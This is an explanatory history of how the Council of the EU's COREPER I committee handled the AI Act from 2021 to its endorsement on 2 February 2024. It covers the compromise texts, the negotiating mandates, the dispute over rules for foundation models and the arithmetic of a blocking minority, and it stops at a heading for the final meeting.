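# COREPER I and the endorsement of the EU AI Act compromise text

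## What COREPER I does and how the Council formed its position on the AI Act, 2021–2022

COREPER I is a committee of diplomats in Brussels that prepares decisions for the Council of the European Union. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, makes EU law together with the elected European Parliament. The name COREPER comes from the French *Comité des représentants permanents*, or Committee of Permanent Representatives. On 2 February 2024, COREPER I endorsed the final text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and has separate rules for models that can serve many purposes. The Council had begun work on it almost three years earlier, mostly below the level of ministers.

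### The committee and its share of the work

Each member state has a permanent representation in Brussels, in effect an embassy to the EU, headed by an ambassador, who has a deputy. The deputies sit on COREPER I and the ambassadors on COREPER II. The deputies usually meet at least once a week, according to the Council of the EU's page *Coreper I*, and can negotiate on behalf of their governments. The deputy from the country holding the Council presidency, which rotates every six months, chairs the meetings. Seven countries held the presidency between the proposal for the AI Act and its adoption: Portugal, Slovenia, France, Czechia, Sweden, Spain and Belgium.

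The deputies' closest aides form the Mertens group, which prepares each meeting and gives an early idea of the positions governments will take. The Antici group does the same for COREPER II.

The two committees divide the Council's business by subject. COREPER II covers foreign affairs, general affairs, economic and financial affairs, and justice and home affairs. COREPER I covers competitiveness, which includes the single market; transport, telecommunications and energy; agriculture and fisheries; environment; employment, social policy and health; and education, youth, culture and sport. The AI Act came to COREPER I as a telecommunications file. It was examined by the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, which the Council of the EU's *List of Council preparatory bodies* (2017) places under transport, telecommunications and energy. COREPER I is also named as the sender,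 as "Permanent Representatives Committee (Part 1)", on the note that put the draft before ministers in November 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Most of the Council's papers on the AI Act have this title and are distinguished by date.

COREPER I handled the AI Act, although some of the Act's most disputed articles concerned the police, whose affairs normally belong to COREPER II. Some delegations wanted a separate law for police, migration and asylum authorities, or at least a separate chapter. The French presidency noted in the Council's progress report of 16 May 2022 that the vast majority of member states preferred to keep one law for all sectors. A separate police law would probably have gone through the justice and home affairs bodies. Instead, experts from those bodies joined the telecommunications officials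 for particular meetings, and the file stayed with COREPER I.

### The steps from proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. A working party of national officials goes through it article by article, and the presidency rewrites it in successive compromise texts to gather support. Issues the officials cannot settle go to COREPER. Under the Council of the EU's working methods, the presidency should send a file to COREPER only when it sees a reasonable prospect of progress there, and should return it to the working party only with precise problems to solve. Once the deputies agree, ministers adopt a "general approach", the Council's position on the draft before it negotiates with Parliament. They can approve a settled item without debate, as an "A" item.

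The next stage is trilogues, closed negotiations between the presidency, representing the Council, and Parliament's lead members, with the Commission present. The general approach serves as the presidency's mandate. If the presidency needs room to concede more, it asks COREPER for a revised mandate, as it did several times in 2023. If the negotiators reach a deal, COREPER decides whether the Council can accept it, and the chair informs Parliament by letter before the formal votes.

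| Step | Date for the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Commission makes its proposal | 21 April 2021 |
| Working party examines and redrafts it | April 2021 to November 2022 |
| COREPER I clears the Council's position | 18 November 2022 |
| Ministers adopt the general approach | 6 December 2022 |
| Presidency, Parliament and Commission hold trilogues | June to December 2023 |
| COREPER I endorses the agreed text | 2 February 2024 |
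| Parliament votes at first reading | 13 March 2024 |
| Ministers adopt the law | 21 May 2024 |

### The letter to Parliament

Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets the order of the formal votes, with Parliament voting first. If the Council approves Parliament's position, the draft becomes law in that wording. Otherwise, the Council adopts its own position and a second reading begins. Article 294 does not provide for trilogues, so Parliament has to vote on a negotiated text before ministers have formally accepted it.

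To address that gap, the chair of COREPER writes to the chair of the responsible parliamentary committee after a deal in trilogue, sets out the agreed text as amendments to the Commission's proposal, and states that the Council is willing to accept it if the full Parliament confirms it. The form of this letter comes from the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Joint declaration on practical arrangements for the codecision procedure* (2007) (codecision is the older name for this legislative procedure). COREPER can approve the letter without ministers because Article 19(7)(k) of the Council's Rules of Procedure lets the deputies or ambassadors approve letters to other institutions. A Council of the EU note from 2026 cites the same provision for an unrelated letter.

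In the Council of the EU's note of 26 January 2024, the presidency proposed wording under which the Council would approve Parliament's first-reading position on the AI Act under Article 294(4) if Parliament adopted it "in the form set out in the compromise package". This was subject only to revision by the lawyer-linguists, who check the legal drafting and make the language versions match.

The promise covers only the exact text, so if Parliament changes one article, the Council is free to refuse the whole. The promise is also political, since ministers still have to vote and a government that went along in COREPER can legally vote the other way. Breaking the promise would still hurt the Council, because it negotiates many laws with the same Parliament. In the 2007 declaration, the institutions also promised not to change an agreed text without explicit consent from both sides, and not to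 let linguistic checks reopen the substance. In practice, COREPER's confirmation is a government's last good opportunity to press for changes. The method is routine, and the Permanent Representatives Committee used it again on 13 May 2026 for amendments to the AI Act, as Digital Watch reported in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

### Voting rules, and why COREPER seldom votes

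Ministers adopt a law such as the AI Act by qualified majority. At least 55% of member states must vote in favour, which in a Council of 27 means 15, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because it adds to neither count. Thirteen states of any size can therefore block a law. So can a smaller group with more than 35% of the population, provided it has at least four members. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, but they still need a fourth state to block a law.

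COREPER has no legislative vote of its own. Under Article 240 TFEU, it prepares the Council's work and may take procedural decisions. The Council's 2009 *Rules of Procedure* require a simple majority for these decisions unless they provide otherwise. On the substance of a law, the deputies state their governments' positions, and the chair works out whether a qualified majority would exist among ministers. Governments in the minority can make the same calculation, and they will often get more from a late concession, or from a statement for the minutes (a recorded declaration that does not change the text), than from a vote they expect to lose.

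The public record is therefore thin. The Council's notes usually give the outcome and attribute objections only to "some delegations" or "several Member States". Information about who held which view comes mostly from journalists and their sources.

### The Slovenian text, late 2021

The telecommunications working party began work on the AI Act proposal under Portugal's presidency in spring 2021. Slovenia took over the presidency in July and did the first redrafting. According to the Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November 2021, the working party met eight times on the proposal between 6 July and 16 November, and the presidency held five online workshops for experts in national capitals. Telecommunications ministers held an informal video meeting devoted to the law on 15 October. They supported a single law across all sectors and asked for more work on its scope and definitions,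 on requirements that companies could technically meet, and on the burden for small firms.

Eighteen governments sent written comments on the first 29 articles. The Slovenian presidency used these comments to write a partial compromise covering Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, and circulated it as the Council of the EU's compromise text of 29 November 2021. It ran out of time for Articles 8 to 22.

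The definition of an AI system came first, because the rest of the law depends on it. Governments worried that the Commission's version would cover ordinary software. The Slovenian presidency added the condition that a system must be able to use "learning, reasoning or modelling" to work out how to reach objectives set by humans. It also explicitly excluded national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state, and systems used solely for research and development.

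The presidency added AI for insurance and AI that controls digital infrastructure, emissions or pollution to the high-risk list. It removed crime analytics by the police and narrowed the entry on detecting deep fakes. The Commission had proposed to ban police from using live facial recognition and similar "real-time" biometric identification in public places, except for certain purposes. The presidency lengthened the list of permitted purposes and made clear that others could operate such systems on behalf of the police. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published the papers under a headline about the Council's aim to simplify mass biometric surveillance, in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council said it had "slightly extended" the permitted purposes. The ban on social scoring, which the Commission had aimed at public authorities, now also covered private companies.

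The Slovenian text also contained the first article on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can be used for many purposes. The Commission had built its proposal around a system's "intended purpose", which did not suit systems built for no particular purpose. Under the new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any requirement. Responsibility would fall on whoever gave the system a regulated purpose and put it on the market under their own name, or integrated it into a high-risk product. A small company building a recruitment tool on a large developer's model would therefore have all the duties for a model it had not made and might not be able to inspect.

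COREPER played only a small part at this stage. The presidency asked it to forward the progress report, and ministers had the file on their agenda for 3 December, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency's work*.

### The French text, early 2022

The French presidency redrafted the rest of the law, Articles 8 to 85, and presented a first complete version on 17 June 2022. Many of its changes made compliance easier. It softened the Commission's requirement that training data be complete and free of errors, which delegations had called almost impossible to meet in most cases. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, would have to manage only risks they could take reasonable measures against. The draft also let law enforcement authorities start using a high-risk system before its conformity assessment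 in urgent cases and seek authorisation afterwards.

The presidency reversed its position on general-purpose AI. It deleted Article 52a and proposed Articles 4a to 4c in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May. The provider of a general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have direct duties even if it did not intend that use. It would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, namely those on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy and cybersecurity, but not those on human oversight and automatic logging. Providers would assess their own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years, and give companies further down the chain the information they needed.

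The text exempted small and medium-sized companies. It also exempted any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. How much the duties affected a large developer would therefore have depended a good deal on how strictly authorities interpreted "good faith". Even so, this was the Council's first text to put obligations on the makers of such systems. The French presidency drafted it some eighteen months before the French government opposed binding rules for foundation models, but a presidency drafts to find agreement among 27 governments, so its text is weak evidence of what its own government wants.

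France left several points open in its May progress report. Some governments still found the definition of AI too broad, and some feared that the high-risk list would include harmless systems. Others wanted to limit the Commission's powers to update the annexes. Governments also held opposing views on police use of AI.

### The general approach of December 2022

The Czech presidency took up those points in July 2022 and produced second, third and fourth compromise texts before its final version in November. COREPER I examined that version on 18 November and agreed unanimously to send it to ministers unchanged. The ministers adopted it as the general approach on 6 December, also unanimously, according to the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister, spoke of a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights in the Council's press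 release that day. Judging by the written record, the deputies approved the text more than they shaped it, since the working party had done the redrafting. However, working party officials act on instructions from their governments, and the notes do not show how far the deputies steered those officials beforehand.

The final text narrowed the definition of AI to systems that use machine learning or "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches. It also removed the annex of AI techniques, which the Commission could have extended on its own. MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology, said the next day that the line between AI and traditional software was still unclear.

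The Council added a test to keep harmless systems out of the high-risk class. A system in a listed area would not count as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action concerned. The Council also removed crime analytics, deep-fake detection by police and the checking of travel documents from the list, and added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. It added defence and military purposes to the exclusions, alongside national security. In *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2022), the law firm Wilson Sonsini judged the result "more business-friendly" than the Commission's proposal. That is fair for most of the text, though the Council also widened some bans and required public authorities to register their use of certain high-risk systems.

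On general-purpose AI, the Council compromised by keeping the French articles in outline but delaying their effect. The high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules made under a law already in force. The Commission would have 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to adopt it. It would first consult and carry out an impact assessment, then adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible. The Council also kept the exemption for providers that ruled out all high-risk uses.

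The delay had a technical justification, since nobody had yet worked out how a rule written for, say, a credit-scoring tool should apply to a model with no fixed use. It also meant that the Commission would settle the matter through an implementing act, which it adopts under the supervision of a committee of national representatives and without a vote in Parliament. In its note to ministers, COREPER I presented this as an advantage because member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

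OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days after the deputies had cleared the text. Ministers adopted it unchanged six days later. The position the Council took into negotiations with Parliament made duties for general-purpose AI depend on possible high-risk uses and on rules still to be written, and it had no separate category for the most capable models.

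## The 2023 negotiating mandates and the dispute over foundation models

Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue followed immediately. Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July and negotiated for the member states in the remaining four trilogues. Parliament wanted more bans than the Council, more duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, and separate rules for foundation models, which are large models that are trained once and then built into many products by their developers or others. The Council's general approach gave the presidency little room to make concessions on these points, so it asked COREPER I for more before every trilogue it led.

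### The revised mandates

| COREPER I meeting | Trilogue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None under Spain | 14 June | The institutions set out their priorities |
| 14 July | 18 July | Agreement on less disputed parts and most measures to support innovation |
| 29 September | 2–3 October | More undisputed parts settled, but no agreement on high-risk systems or the law's scope |
| 20 October | 24 October | Agreement on how to classify high-risk systems |
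| 29 November and 1 December | 6–8 December | Provisional deal on the whole law |

Each time, the presidency consulted the telecommunications working party and then sent the deputies a note. The presidency first listed the articles that officials had provisionally agreed with Parliament and asked the deputies to confirm them. A table showed the three institutions' versions beside a draft agreement, with settled rows in green, rows awaiting Parliament's final checks in yellow, and rows needing a political decision in red. The presidency then proposed compromises on the open points and asked delegations what "flexibility" they had.

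In the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023, the presidency asked governments for flexibility on the test for high-risk systems. Systems in the listed areas would count as high-risk unless the provider concluded, using three criteria, that its system posed no significant risk. The provider would have to document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities could make random checks. The presidency also asked governments to give up an exemption for small and very small firms in credit scoring and insurance, arguing that the effect on people's rights did not depend on company size. The October trilogue in Strasbourg did not settle the classification, but the presidency succeeded at the next one with the same mandate.

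The presidency dated the September meeting to 19 September in the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023, but to 29 September in a note five weeks earlier. The later date is correct, since the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023) lists the AI Act under Friday 29 September and the presidency did not send its request until 25 September.

The deputies could refuse a presidency's request for a mandate. On 6 December, they failed to agree on a revised mandate for a law on shares with multiple votes, and two days later they did not accept one on social security coordination, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024). The presidency obtained a mandate each time it asked for one on the AI Act.

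The last request was by far the largest, covering twelve open topics over two meetings. The presidency acknowledged that governments had "very limited flexibilities" on bans. It proposed to accept Parliament's ban on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, and narrow versions of two other bans. Most of what it rejected would go on the high-risk list instead. It wanted to keep almost all the Council's exceptions for the police, but offered to have police forces register their high-risk systems in a non-public database.

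### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The fundamental rights impact assessment is a good example of how the presidency used these mandates. Parliament wanted every organisation to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before using it, but the Council's position contained no such duty. In the Council of the EU's note of 24 November, the presidency told the deputies that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement. It also pointed out that the assessment was closely linked to the bans and the police exceptions, on which governments could concede less.

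The presidency offered a lighter version, in which only public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest would have to carry out the assessment. They could leave out anything that another legal duty already covered, such as the impact assessment under data protection law. They would check that the provider had met its obligations, then concentrate on the remaining risks. Parliament had also wanted a six-week consultation, which public bodies could replace by sending the results to the supervisory authority on a standard form.

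The final text kept the duty and most of these limits. The duty covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Parliament secured the duty with a slightly wider scope than the presidency had offered, while the Council avoided extending it to every user.

The negotiators came closer to Parliament's position on fines. The general approach had set the top fine, for breaking one of the bans, at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and Parliament wanted 7%. The presidency listed fines among the twelve open topics for the last trilogue. According to the Council of the EU's press release on the agreement, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the deal set the top fine at 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher.

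### The tiered approach of October

Foundation models were harder to agree on because the Council and Parliament had regulated different things. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk applications, and left the details to the Commission. Parliament's Article 28b wrote requirements for the models into the law, whatever their later use.

The presidency outlined a tiered compromise in a Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023 and asked the deputies for early feedback. All providers of foundation models would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, and give information to the companies building on it. Providers of "very capable" models would also submit to regular red-teaming, in which outside testers try to find a model's weaknesses, and to checks by independent auditors. They would also need a system for assessing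 and reducing risks. Similar red-teaming and risk-management duties would apply to general-purpose systems used at scale, provisionally defined as those with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users in the EU. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise the models centrally.

The presidency proposed to identify very capable models mainly by how much computation their training used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. It admitted that computation was a stand-in for capability, because nobody yet had reliable tools to predict or measure what such models could do. The evidence linking the two was recent and came only from language models. A provider could therefore argue that its model did not belong in the class despite exceeding the threshold, and the AI Office could add a model that fell below it.

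The negotiators discussed these ideas on 24 October without reaching agreement, though the press afterwards reported broad support for the tiers. In early November, however, France, Germany and Italy objected in the working party to binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November.

### The French, German and Italian non-paper

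Later in November, the three governments set out their alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in a joint non-paper, an informal position document. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities, performance and limits. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, though governments could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the rules.

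The governments mainly argued that the risk lies in how people use AI. The same model can help a student with an essay or help an employer reject job applicants, and the Act already had strict rules for the second case. They believed separate rules for models would depart from the law's risk-based and technology-neutral design. They also thought the technology was changing too fast for untested legal requirements, which might burden European developers as they tried to catch up with American ones.

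All three governments had accepted duties for general-purpose AI in the general approach a year earlier. This was not necessarily inconsistent with their later position, since those duties depended on a possible high-risk use and Parliament's did not. Since then, former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral AI in Paris in spring 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer in Heidelberg, had announced a funding round of more than $500 million in November. Press reports described both companies as influential with their governments. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral and publicly criticised Parliament's approach.

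A commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it matters which duties would have affected these companies. Mistral's first model would have faced only the basic duties, mostly documentation, so the stricter tier was a concern about its future models. The first model had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, it would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens to reach even the lower threshold that the negotiators eventually chose, far more than any developer was then known to use.

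### The arguments over self-regulation

Parliament's negotiators refused to leave foundation models to codes of conduct alone, and many AI researchers supported them. They argued that regulating only the final use would make small firms responsible for faults in a large developer's model, as under the Slovenian text of 2021. In October, the presidency had similarly told the deputies that companies needed information from model developers to build systems that complied with the Act.

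Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, replied that product rules would affect the models indirectly. He argued that companies with their own legal duties would choose well-documented models, so developers would compete to provide good documentation. He compared models to programming languages, which nobody regulates just because someone can write malware in them. The comparison is not very convincing, because a model's training largely determines what it will do, while a programming language has no learned behaviour. Competition might work where customers have a choice, but a small firm has little power to demand information from a dominant supplier.

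A second disagreement concerned risks that no single product creates. In its October note, the presidency mentioned mass disinformation and danger to public health, and argued that models with capabilities their developers did not fully understand needed special attention. Rules for particular uses would not deal well with a danger that comes from the same model being available everywhere. But the presidency also conceded that knowledge of these risks and of the tools to manage them was "still evolving", which is a good argument for the three governments' preferred method, codes that developers and authorities can revise quickly.

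The need for frequent updates is a weaker argument against enforcement, because a code can change often and still have legal consequences for a developer that ignores it. It was also unclear how self-regulation without sanctions would be mandatory. A developer that spent money on testing could fall behind a competitor that did not, and the authorities would have had to wait for repeated breaches before they could do much.

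### What COREPER I authorised on 1 December

The presidency could not simply outvote the three governments, which were one state short of a blocking minority. It left foundation models out of its first request for the final trilogue. It then sent a separate proposal on them in a Council of the EU note dated 28 November 2023, three days before the meeting that had to decide on it.

The presidency said the new text contained "only very limited obligations", but these were legally binding. All providers of general-purpose AI models, the new term for foundation models, would have to evaluate their models, keep technical documentation, inform companies further down the supply chain, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They would also have to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software could detect them. According to a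 footnote, the introduction to the law would mention model cards as one way of providing the documentation.

Some models would count as having "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could do serious harm across the EU. The law would presume that a model had such capabilities if its training had used more than 10^26 FLOPs. A model could also qualify through its reach, which the law would presume to be sufficient at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers of these models would assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattacks and help the Commission prepare codes of practice.

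The codes were the main concession to the non-paper. Providers could demonstrate compliance by following an approved code or by showing the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. The text no longer included the October plan for regular external red-teaming and independent audits, but the Commission could still appoint experts to evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The presidency left the size of the fines blank and suggested a delay of one year after the necessary implementing acts.

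It also asked whether governments could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, and where they could give up implementing acts. Parliament preferred delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block after the Commission adopts them. The points at issue included the rules for updating the computation threshold.

COREPER I started on the mandate on 29 November and "finished preparing" it on 1 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023). Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* confirms the approval. The official record doesn't include the delegations' answers or any conditions they attached. The note of 28 November is therefore good evidence of what the presidency asked for on foundation models, though it is less reliable for determining exactly how much freedom the presidency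 received.

### The December deal and the threshold

Agence Europe reported before the last trilogue that some governments doubted the presidency could finish the negotiations in December. The talks began on the afternoon of 6 December and ended late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours by Agence Europe's count. COREPER I met on the morning of the first day and at 18:00 on the last, but the Council of the EU's record shows no discussion of the AI Act at either meeting. The presidency may well have consulted capitals informally, but the deputies did not formally revise its mandate during the talks.

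The negotiators kept the basic structure that the presidency had put to COREPER I. Providers of all general-purpose models would have transparency duties, providers of models with systemic risk would have additional duties, and both could use codes of practice to comply. The negotiators lowered the compute threshold for systemic risk from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs.

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOPs after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and 10^26 after about 170 trillion. On 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second, reaching 10^25 takes about 29 days and reaching 10^26 takes more than nine months. At the time, leading developers were increasing their training computation roughly four- to fivefold each year, so a threshold of 10^25 rather than 10^26 brought the stricter duties forward by about a year and a half for them. The difference could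 be longer for developers further behind.

The change also determined whether the stricter tier would include any models already on the market. OpenAI has not published the training computation of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. With a threshold of 10^26, probably no existing model would have qualified on computation alone. That would have been close to the presidency's aim in October of covering the most advanced models expected in 2024 or 2025. The United States had chosen 10^26 that same month as the threshold for reporting duties in its executive order on AI.

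Some changes relaxed the rules. In the completed text, having 10,000 business users no longer automatically puts a model in the systemic-risk class, although the Commission can consider that number when it designates a model. The duty to evaluate models, which includes adversarial testing, now applies only to those with systemic risk, and the duty to mark synthetic content moved to the providers of AI systems. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the documentation duties, which suited Mistral because it had published its first model openly. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, as Parliament wanted.

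| | Non-paper | Text before COREPER I on 1 December | Deal as completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the rules | Codes of conduct | Duties in law, with codes as a way to comply | Duties in law, with codes as a way to comply |
| Documentation | Model cards | Technical documentation, possibly using model cards | Technical documentation, with an exemption for many open-source models |
| Presumption of systemic risk | No separate tier | 10^26 FLOPs, or 10,000 business users | 10^25 FLOPs |
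| Fines for model providers | None at first | Amount left open, with a delay | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The three governments lost on their main demand, that the law should regulate uses and leave the models to self-regulation. They had more success with the method, since developers could help write the codes that would shape much of what the duties meant in practice. They also wanted no sanctions at first but got only a delay, with the adopted law allowing the Commission to fine model providers starting one year after their duties began to apply. Much of the softening happened between the October outline and the text of 28 November, before the final round with Parliament. The non-paper probably contributed to it, though the presidency was also consulting the other 24 governments in those weeks.

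## How COREPER I came to endorse the text on 2 February 2024

The negotiators announced their deal on 8 December 2023, before governments had a complete written version. Five days later, Franziska Brantner, a state secretary at the German economy ministry, told a Bundestag committee that her government could give only a provisional opinion, based on oral accounts and some written parts. A justice ministry official expected the full package around Christmas, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). COREPER I still had to confirm the deal, and France, Germany and Italy had eight weeks to decide whether to support it.

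### Fitting the recitals to the articles

The negotiators had agreed on the articles in December and left the recitals for later. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and terms. They impose no duties, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, so a government that could no longer change a rule could still try to influence its interpretation. According to the Council of the EU's note of 26 January, negotiators from both institutions spent January bringing the recitals into line with the articles.

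Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's copy of the draft from the afternoon of 21 January, shows some of this work. Recital 6 explains the definition of an AI system, which governments had argued about since 2021. The key feature is the ability to "infer", for example to work out a prediction or decision from data, so software that only carries out rules written entirely by people falls outside the law. Recital 7b covers systems that sort people into categories by their physical features, but excludes photo filters that let online shoppers preview a product on themselves. One sentence, on a separate law about platform work, was still in square brackets because negotiations on that law had not finished.

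By 23 January, governments were examining the compromise text in a four-column document of almost 900 pages, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency on 1 January, presented the text at a technical meeting on 24 January. Most governments kept reservations because they had not had time to analyse it fully, according to Bertuzzi (2024), a journalist at the news site Euractiv.

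Some delegations also asked about open-source models, exemptions and when the rules would start to apply, and several thought inconsistent definitions could cause legal uncertainty. France and Germany reportedly wanted to reopen discussion of general-purpose AI, and some governments wanted a smaller role for the AI Office, according to Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*.

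### Why Belgium offered the text as it stood

In its note of 26 January, the presidency asked COREPER I to endorse the text and authorise the letter informing Parliament that the Council would accept it. The presidency resisted requests for significant changes, so governments had to accept or reject the text as a whole.

One reason was that the deal consisted largely of concessions traded with Parliament. The Council had kept all its exceptions for the police, including testing high-risk systems in real conditions without prior authorisation. In return, it had accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies meeting similar conditions, would supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement. It had also kept the police's exemption from conformity assessment in urgent cases, without a judge's approval, but had to restore the Commission's control over exemptions. If the Council had reopened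 the rules on models, Parliament could have reopened these points.

The presidency was also short of time. Parliament would hold its last votes in April, before the European elections in June, and the lawyer-linguists needed several weeks to check the text. If the text was not ready for those votes, the law would be left to a newly elected Parliament and, later, a new Commission. The tight timetable also limited last-minute lobbying, and Bertuzzi says this was another of Belgium's motives.

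The presidency used its note to argue for the deal as well as describe it. It called the fundamental rights impact assessment "relatively easy to comply with" and stressed that the Commission could not fine model providers in the first year. It also admitted where the deal departed from the revised mandate, which had limited the top fine to 6.5% of turnover and left updates of the computation threshold to implementing acts. It pointed out that the agreed threshold was still higher than Parliament had first wanted.

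### Germany's coalition dispute

Germany had a coalition government of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and the liberal, pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). Robert Habeck's economy ministry (Greens) and Marco Buschmann's justice ministry (FDP) shared the lead on the AI Act. Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs and transport, did not have the lead but became the main opponent of the deal within the government. The dispute therefore did not follow party lines exactly, since the FDP-led justice ministry had helped represent Germany in the negotiations.

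The difference was already visible in the Bundestag committee on 13 December. Brantner was broadly positive and said the negotiators had adopted Germany's idea of using codes of practice for models without systemic risk. Wissing told the committee that he did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market and would look closely at the written result. He preferred the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Thomas Jarzombek, an opposition Christian Democrat, called the deal the "worst of both worlds" because it allowed biometric surveillance while burdening foundation models with bureaucracy.

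Table.Media reported that FDP members of the European Parliament rejected the deal and that by 12 January it was unclear how Germany would vote. The German government usually abstains when coalition partners cannot agree on an EU law, and an abstention would have counted against the text. Wissing therefore only had to prevent his colleagues from agreeing to support it. By 29 January, the Chancellery had intervened, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024).

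The industry Wissing wanted to protect was less willing than he was to see the law fail. The KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, criticised several parts of the text, especially the definition of AI. But it asked whether failure might do more damage than adopting the text, since the elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months about using AI in their products.

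On 30 January, Wissing dropped his opposition, and the economy and justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Wissing spoke of an "acceptable compromise" and said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized companies, but gave no details, as Ersen, Rinke and Chambers reported in *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (2024). He also promised to avoid "double regulation" when implementing the law, according to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024).

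A spokesman for Wissing told Politico that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also quoted the remark. Medical devices already need approval under their own EU law, so manufacturers could face two sets of checks on one product. But the agreed text covered medical devices, so the Commission could not exempt them with a clarification. It could at most help make the two laws work together.

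### Counting a blocking minority

Germany's decision affected whether opponents could form a blocking minority in the Council, which requires at least four member states representing more than 35% of the EU's population. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, Germany had about 84.4 million inhabitants at the start of 2023, France 68.1 million and Italy 58.9 million, out of an EU total of about 448.4 million.

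| Governments withholding support | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 47% | No, one state short |
| Germany, France, Italy and Austria | 49% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia | 32% | No, too little population |
| France alone | 15% | No |

While Germany was undecided, any fourth country, however small, could have completed a blocking minority with Germany, France and Italy. The table uses Austria and Slovakia because both recorded concerns on 2 February, though neither is known to have planned to oppose the law. To block the text without Germany, France and Italy would have needed at least two more states with about 30 million inhabitants between them. Austria and Slovakia together have fewer than 15 million.

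On 24 January, more than thirteen governments had reservations about the text, enough to block a law by number alone. Most of these reservations came from governments that were still reading the text, not from ones that opposed it. But a block was still a real danger. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU Council attempts to reassure other Member States* (2024) reported that several governments had left open the possibility of not supporting the text. After Wissing's announcement, the threat of a block had "lessened considerably", Mangin wrote in *Artificial intelligence*.

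### French hesitation and Italian caution

France was the main opponent of the deal after December. According to Bertuzzi, it tried to delay the vote in COREPER I and gather enough opponents to win concessions or even reject the deal. France needed the other opponents because Belgium had little reason to make concessions to a government that could not block the text.

The French government was divided. The economy ministry led the criticism of the deal because it wanted to protect companies such as Mistral. The culture ministry supported it because the rules on training data would benefit copyright holders. The interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police, which renegotiating with Parliament would have put at risk.

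After Germany announced its support, France agreed to the text "with strict conditions". These all concerned how the Commission would apply the law. France wanted a balance between transparency and trade secrets, and didn't want the law to hamper the development of competitive models. It also asked the Commission not to overburden companies with high-risk obligations, and to reassess the threshold and criteria for models with systemic risk.

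Italy had less at stake because it had no leading AI start-up to defend. It was also chairing the G7 that year, with AI as one of its main topics, and Bertuzzi reports that the government wanted to avoid drama despite its discontent. Briganti reported in *EU countries reach agreement on AI* that Alessio Butti, the Italian undersecretary for technological innovation, later called the agreement a "historic moment" and praised Italy's "decisive contribution" to it. Yet the government had signed the non-paper against binding rules for models about ten weeks earlier.

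### The meeting of 2 February

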